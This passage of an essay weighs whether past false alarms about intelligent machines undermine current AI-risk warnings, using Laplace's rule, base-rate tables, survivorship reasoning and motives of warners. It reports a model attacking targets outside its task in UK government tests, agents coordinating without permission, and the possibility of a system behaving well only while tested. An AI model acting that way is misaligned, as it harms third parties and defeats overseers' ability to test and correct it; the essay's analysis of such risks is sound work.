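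President Trump refused to slow AI development. CBS News reported in September that he had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September he promised never to "stifle" AI. That day he also signed an accord at the White House with the heads of six technology companies, including Amodei's and Altman's. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. It calls for companies to check their own work and does not limit how much the government may delegate.

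The two governments have also begun to talk. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Beijing's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The United States said both sides had agreed to its name, while Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term. The difference may only reflect diplomatic taste. If it reflects different expectations, the two could find it hard to agree on what they are trying to prevent, because a government that expects superintelligence soon will see a high *q*, a decisive prize or both, and one that expects ordinary AI may see neither.

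The dialogue does not restrict anything yet. The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, did not restrict anything either, but the two countries reached their first agreement to limit long-range missiles nine years later.

### Old premises and new evidence

Each part of the present argument has a historical counterpart, and the evidence for some parts has changed much more than for others.

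| Present premise | Earlier counterpart | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation gives a state an advantage | Dubarle's governing machine (1948); Cade's "mechanical ministers" (1966) | Rapid gains inside AI companies; little evidence about governments |
| Rivals cannot verify restraint | Claims of a Soviet cybernetics gap; secret Soviet work on biological weapons | Satellites can find data centres, but cannot show who makes the decisions |
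| Delegation accumulates | Butler's owner who must buy the better machine; Ellul's techniques that require more techniques | Claude's growing share of Anthropic's research, under human supervision |
| The state stops needing its citizens | The workers in *R.U.R.*; the Ad Hoc Committee's "voiceless people" (1964) | No effect on total employment in the Danish and American studies |
| Nobody can turn back | Butler's claim that people are already slaves; Kahn's Doomsday Machine | Companies have stopped agents and delayed models |
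| AI systems become powers | Good's two machines (1962); *Colossus* | Agents have coordinated without permission, but have not sought lasting power |

The most obvious difference from earlier fears is that the machines now exist. Turing and Good reasoned about computers that nobody had built, and Kennedy's advisers worried about a Soviet network that never connected the factories it was supposed to control. Researchers can now test whether an AI system follows its instructions, but they cannot yet test how a state would treat citizens it no longer needed.

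They can also measure how behaviour changes from one model to the next. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. The model attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). Nobody was harmed, and the released version refuses advanced requests of this kind, but the increase runs against the expectation that better models would keep more closely to their instructions.

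Some of the people who build the machines now warn about them too. In 1960, Norbert Wiener worried about Arthur Samuel's checkers program, and Samuel told people not to. Amodei and Altman know their systems better than most of their critics do, but they also have reasons to exaggerate. Frightening claims can make their products sound powerful, and rules that large companies can afford may keep smaller ones out. OpenAI's decision to shelve a finished model is more convincing than either man's words because the company gave something up.

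## Whether past false alarms count against present warnings

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman are the latest of many people to warn about intelligent machines. Sceptics argue that people have predicted since the 1860s that machines would take over, and this has not happened, so the current warnings are probably wrong too.

### What the sceptics infer

*The Original AI Doomer*, a 2023 article by Louis Anslow in Pessimists Archive, uses past false alarms to cast doubt on present warnings. Anslow recalls that Norbert Wiener began a lecture on automation by admitting that Samuel Butler's prediction of rule by machines had not come true, then claimed that things had changed because machines were now much more advanced. Anslow writes that Wiener's own prophecies also failed, "but this time - like last time - it is different". The investor Marc Andreessen, whose endorsement Pessimists Archive displays,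 calls the present alarm a panic and says it is "not even the first for AI".

In *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (Pessimists Archive, 2023), Archie McKenzie compares the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich, a biologist who predicted in 1968 that overpopulation would cause enormous famines. World population has since more than doubled without them, and McKenzie is certain that Yudkowsky will prove equally wrong. But Ehrlich was mistaken about how much food farmers could grow, which is not evidence about how an AI system will behave. McKenzie's better argument doesn't depend on whether Ehrlich was right. Yudkowsky often compares a superintelligent machine to a chess computer, and McKenzie replies that chess, unlike the real world, has fixed rules and lets a computer practise millions of times.

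Diane Proudfoot's *Mocking AI Panic*, published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2015, relies more on Alan Turing's attitude than on past false alarms. If Turing gently mocked such fears, then someone who understood computers very well was calm about them. But he died in 1954, before Arthur Samuel's checkers program had learned to beat its programmer.

Ben Landau-Taylor makes the most careful version of this argument in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026). He finds no popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation until just after the First World War. Since then, he argues, such fears have followed a pattern. Experts describe something that would end civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then use looser assumptions to describe it vividly as happening within a decade or two. Journalists and novelists drop the caveats, and the public waits twenty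 or thirty years before losing interest.

Landau-Taylor wants people to judge each prediction on its technical merits and to insist on a complete argument, including the step from "possible" to "soon", which he thinks earlier prophets skipped. He does not conclude that the fear of AI is false. *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, an essay on the 1920s, similarly cautions that the historical echo "doesn't mean that today's fears have no basis".

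### Eight failures and a ninth warning

Pierre-Simon Laplace, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, worked out how to estimate the chance of an event from its record alone. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, his rule of succession puts the chance that it happens next time at

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession assumes that, before the first alarm, every possible rate of correct alarms was equally likely. After eight alarms that all proved false, the chance that the ninth is right is (0 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 10%. Sceptics would therefore be right to call the ninth alarm "probably wrong", but a 10% chance of losing control to machines would still be a serious risk.

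This is only an illustration, and it works only if a reader of the list would have no reason to think one alarm more likely to be true than another. Here are eight real warnings, with the dates by which they were supposed to come true. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the phrase Butler used instead of a date.

| Warning | When it was due | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863: machines become the superior race | "In the course of ages" | Not yet due |
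| Wiener, 1949: automation causes an unemployment crisis | By 1969 | Failed |
| Turing, 1951: machines may overtake people | Within a thousand years, if at all | Not yet due |
| Good, 1962: a machine surpasses human intelligence | 1978 | Failed |
| Schlesinger, 1962: Soviet computers give Moscow a tremendous advantage | 1970 | Failed |
| Ad Hoc Committee, 1964: private industry creates few new jobs | The next few years | Failed |
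| Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1983: Japan takes the lead in computing | About 1992 | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993: machines surpass human intelligence | By 2030 | Not yet due |

Five of the eight warnings have failed, and for five failures Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/7, or about 14%, that the next will come true. But two of those five were about jobs, two were about rival states whose people would have stayed in charge, and only I. J. Good's was about a machine more intelligent than people. For a single failure the rule gives one in three, but with so little data that figure comes mostly from Laplace's starting assumption and is no reason to believe the chance really is one in three.

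The warnings are not independent either. Turing and Wiener both cited Butler, and Good had discussed intelligent machines with Turing during the war. If several people repeat one another's forecast and it fails, it counts more as one failure than as several.

The blogger Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, objects that sceptics choose their examples selectively. Pessimists Archive documents moral panics, so it leaves out alarms that proved true. Alexander lists dangers that people worried about too little, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. Some of these had been predicted, as when the physiologist Yandell Henderson correctly warned in 1925 that leaded petrol would slowly poison the public. Adding two true alarms to eight false ones raises Laplace's figure from 10% to 25%. A fair count would need a list of warnings compiled by someone who didn't know which had proved true, and Alexander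 doubts that anyone has made one.

Some warnings are also hard to classify as right or wrong. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly through air attack. In Palladium, Landau-Taylor counts this as a failed prophecy, and civilisation did survive. But he also estimates that the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, and he credits Baldwin's generation with foreseeing the bombing of cities. A government that had dismissed Baldwin as an alarmist would have been badly unprepared for the war.

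### How much a warning is worth

One can also treat a warning as evidence of danger, like a smoke alarm. Suppose that 5% of possible dangers are real, and that people warn about 90% of the real ones and 60% of the others. Out of 1,000 possible dangers, 50 are real, and people warn about 45 of them. They also warn about 570 of the 950 that are not real. So 45 of the 615 warnings are true, and hearing one raises the chance of danger from 5% to only about 7.3%.

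| How often people warn when there is no danger | Chance of danger after a warning |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5.0% |
| 60% | 7.3% |
| 30% | 13.6% |
| 10% | 32.1% |

A history of false alarms is a reason to choose a higher row of the table. In the top row, people warn about everything, so a warning carries no information and the chance of danger stays at 5%, where it started. McKenzie goes wrong here, because false alarms can make a warning worthless without making the danger any less likely. A homeowner whose smoke detector goes off whenever he makes toast should stop trusting it, but he has learned nothing about whether his wiring is safe.

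These figures are illustrations too. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts such probabilities with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who calculated from parish records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth birthday. Anyone could check Graunt's calculation against those records, but no comparable records exist for technological dangers.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. Someone who begins at 0.1% instead of 5% ends at only 0.15%. The philosopher David Thorstad defends a low starting point in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, and thinks the arguments for a large near-term risk from AI are too weak to move anyone far from it. He and Yudkowsky disagree about those arguments, and neither could settle the disagreement by counting past false alarms.

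### Warnings that were early or never due

Three of the eight warnings in the first table are not yet due, so they have not failed. Others may have been early. Gilbert Burck wrote in 1964 that computers would mass-produce popular songs in about twenty years. Fortune's *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (2024) puts his forecast "off by at least a factor of three", meaning it took about sixty years. A sceptic could have called the forecast false in 1984, but by 2024 people could order a song from a machine.

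In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander defends repeated warnings with the example of a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. His doctor warns him that 100 mg might not be safe, but he takes it and feels fine. She gives the same warning about 250 mg and 500 mg, and he is fine both times. He decides that she is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor made no false prediction, because she had said only that each dose might be dangerous.

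daveshap, in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, reasons much as the patient did. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. They did not, and two years later he observed that "nothing bad happened either". But the letter's signatories were worried about systems that companies had yet to build, so two quiet years could not show that they were wrong.

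The sceptics reply that a warning without a deadline can never fail, so it deserves no credit for not having failed. In Pessimists Archive, McKenzie quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asks how many years the world has to go on existing before a prophet admits that his reason was wrong. At 90, Ehrlich still thought that his only mistake had been the dates. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related complaint about Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, whose theory, they argue, explains every new observation after the fact and predicts none beforehand.

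It is fair to ask for a deadline from anyone who claims to be nearly certain of a danger. A doctor who warns only that the next dose might be dangerous does not need to give one, but she should be able to name a blood test that would change her mind. People who expect AI to escape control could likewise say in advance which test results, over how many generations of models, would lead them to lower their estimate of the risk.

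### Harms that people prevented

A danger may also fail to arrive because people acted on the warning. In 1889 New Yorkers saw the lineman John Feeks electrocuted among the overhead wires, and the outcry helped get the wires moved underground. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, lists electricity among the beneficial inventions that once caused alarm. Some of that alarm was justified, and electricity became safer partly because of it. Landau-Taylor similarly counts pollution as an apocalypse that never came, but he also explains that rich countries made their industries clean up and manufacturers replaced the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

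The sceptics can answer that anyone who credits a warning with preventing harm has to show that people acted because of it and that the harm would otherwise have come. The millennium bug shows how hard this can be. In the 1990s programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong, even in Italy, where people had prepared much less. Perhaps most of the repairs were unnecessary, or perhaps Italy benefited from software that others had already fixed.

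The objection that a warning may have prevented the disaster it predicted rarely applies to fears of machines outcompeting people. Nobody carried out Wiener's proposals to the car workers' union, yet the unemployment he predicted did not arrive. The Soviet computer network failed because Soviet ministries obstructed it, not because anyone had warned about it. The evidence suggests that there was no disaster to prevent in either case.

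### Nobody left to keep the record

If an alarm about human extinction had ever been true, nobody would be alive to record it. Any list of past extinction alarms will therefore contain only false ones, however dangerous the world has been.

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of planet, and each planet receives eight warnings of extinction. Each warning has a 20% chance of being true on dangerous planets and a 1% chance on safe ones. About 17% of the dangerous planets and 92% of the safe ones survive all eight warnings. Historians on every surviving planet find the same record of eight false alarms. A historian could still reason that her planet is about 85% likely to be safe, because most surviving planets are. Philosophers disagree about whether people may count their own survival as evidence in this way.

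The sceptics can fairly reply that if most of the historical fears had come true, people would have survived to report it. Unemployed workers could have complained, and American historians could have recorded a Soviet victory. Butler even expected the machines to keep people as contented domestic animals.

A few of the warnings did concern extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that engineers will get only one try at making a superintelligent machine safe, because it will kill them if they fail. Barnett and colleagues reply that AI will first pass through a long stage in which, like Microsoft today, it can resist control in some situations but cannot take over the world, and that engineers will see and correct failures during that stage. On this view, a true alarm about extinction would come after smaller true alarms, which people would survive.

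The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 partly fits their prediction, since people discovered it and OpenAI paused some of its training. But the reply depends on weaker systems failing in ways similar to stronger ones, and on people being able to see those failures. A system that behaved well only while it was too weak to win, or while somebody was testing it, would give no such warning.

### "This time it is different"

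People who warn about AI now can respond to past false alarms by saying that the machines of 1863 and 1960 could not have taken over, but those of the near future might. Anslow argues in Pessimists Archive that Wiener gave this answer too. Wiener was right that machines had improved since Butler's time, but they were still nowhere near taking over.

If such machines are possible at all, the answer will one day be correct, so Wiener's use of it is not enough reason to reject it. Testing it means asking why an earlier forecast failed and whether the same obstacle remains. Good's forecast for 1978 failed because nobody could build a machine that did research. AI systems now do some research, so his mistake is no longer a good reason to dismiss his successors. But what machines can do has changed much more than the evidence that they would want to rule, or could keep power if they took it.

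Sceptics can also point to the argument by Barnett and colleagues that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI noticed problems and fixed them. However, in the British tests GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than an earlier model did, which is a reason to doubt that this trend will simply continue.

### Who gains from a warning

James O'Sullivan calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power" in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema. He argues that executives who warn that AI might destroy humanity, while racing to build it, present themselves as the only people responsible enough to be trusted with it. This helps them attract investment and avoid democratic control. He says it also draws attention away from people whom existing systems already harm, such as warehouse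 workers whose every movement an algorithm directs. He notes that the promised date has stayed "a couple of decades" away since the middle of the twentieth century, which is soon enough to justify spending now but too far off for anyone to be held to account.

Aldo Mascareño (2024), in *Contemporary visions of the next apocalypse*, explains that stories presenting a catastrophe as inevitable unless people act at once help justify political action and bring in money. But a warning can serve these purposes and still be true, as when a fire brigade warns about the danger of fires to get a new engine.

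The motive behind a warning affects how much the warning is worth as evidence. Suppose an executive would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 85% of the time if it were not, because warnings make his product sound powerful. His warning then raises the estimated chance of danger only from 5% to about 5.3%. A warning from somebody who loses by giving it should count for more. Wiener, for example, turned down a corporation that wanted his advice on automation. Motive still does not settle whether a claim is true. O'Sullivan largely accepts this, and writes that his case for democratic control does not depend on whether superintelligence arrives.

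The charge also doesn't explain the early warnings. Butler was a sheep farmer with no machines to sell, and Good wrote his most pessimistic prediction in an autobiographical note that almost nobody read.

Sceptics have interests as well. Pessimists Archive says its supporters include organisations that want to encourage and defend technological progress. Andreessen invests in AI companies, and Barnett and his co-authors founded one. If motives were enough to refute an argument, the sceptics' own argument from the historical record would fail, so it is better to judge both sides by their arguments.

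### Two kinds of mistake

The more carefully a government avoids acting on false alarms, the more often it will ignore real dangers, and vice versa.

McKenzie thinks false alarms can do terrible harm. He blames Ehrlich's ideas for forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, and argues that slowing AI would kill people whom new drugs could have saved. He overstates Ehrlich's influence, since India began a national family-planning programme in 1952, sixteen years before Ehrlich's book. But fear of overpopulation did help to justify both policies, and the people they injured gained nothing from them. An essay in Persuasion adds that AI might protect humanity from other disasters, for instance by helping design vaccines against new viruses, so holding it back could be dangerous. Ignoring dangers has also done harm, as it did with tobacco.

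A rough calculation shows why people who fear extinction are willing to risk a false alarm. Suppose AI would prevent a million deaths a year, and a six-month pause would delay all of this benefit by six months. The pause would result in 500,000 deaths, while extinction would kill more than eight billion people. The pause would therefore save lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about one in 16,000.

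Anyone could use this calculation to justify almost any precaution by naming a large enough disaster. Nobody has shown that a pause would lower the risk by even one in 16,000, and it might raise the risk if less careful developers caught up in the meantime. Landau-Taylor's demand for a complete argument therefore applies to the case for a pause as well as to the case for the danger.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on whether people can undo their response to it. After the false alarms of June 1980, American bomber crews could switch their engines off. An unnecessary pause in training wastes time and money, and some patients may die waiting for a drug, but the companies can resume training. Nobody could undo the sterilisations. Yudkowsky has proposed that governments destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. That could start a war, so a government would need much stronger evidence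 for an airstrike than for a pause.
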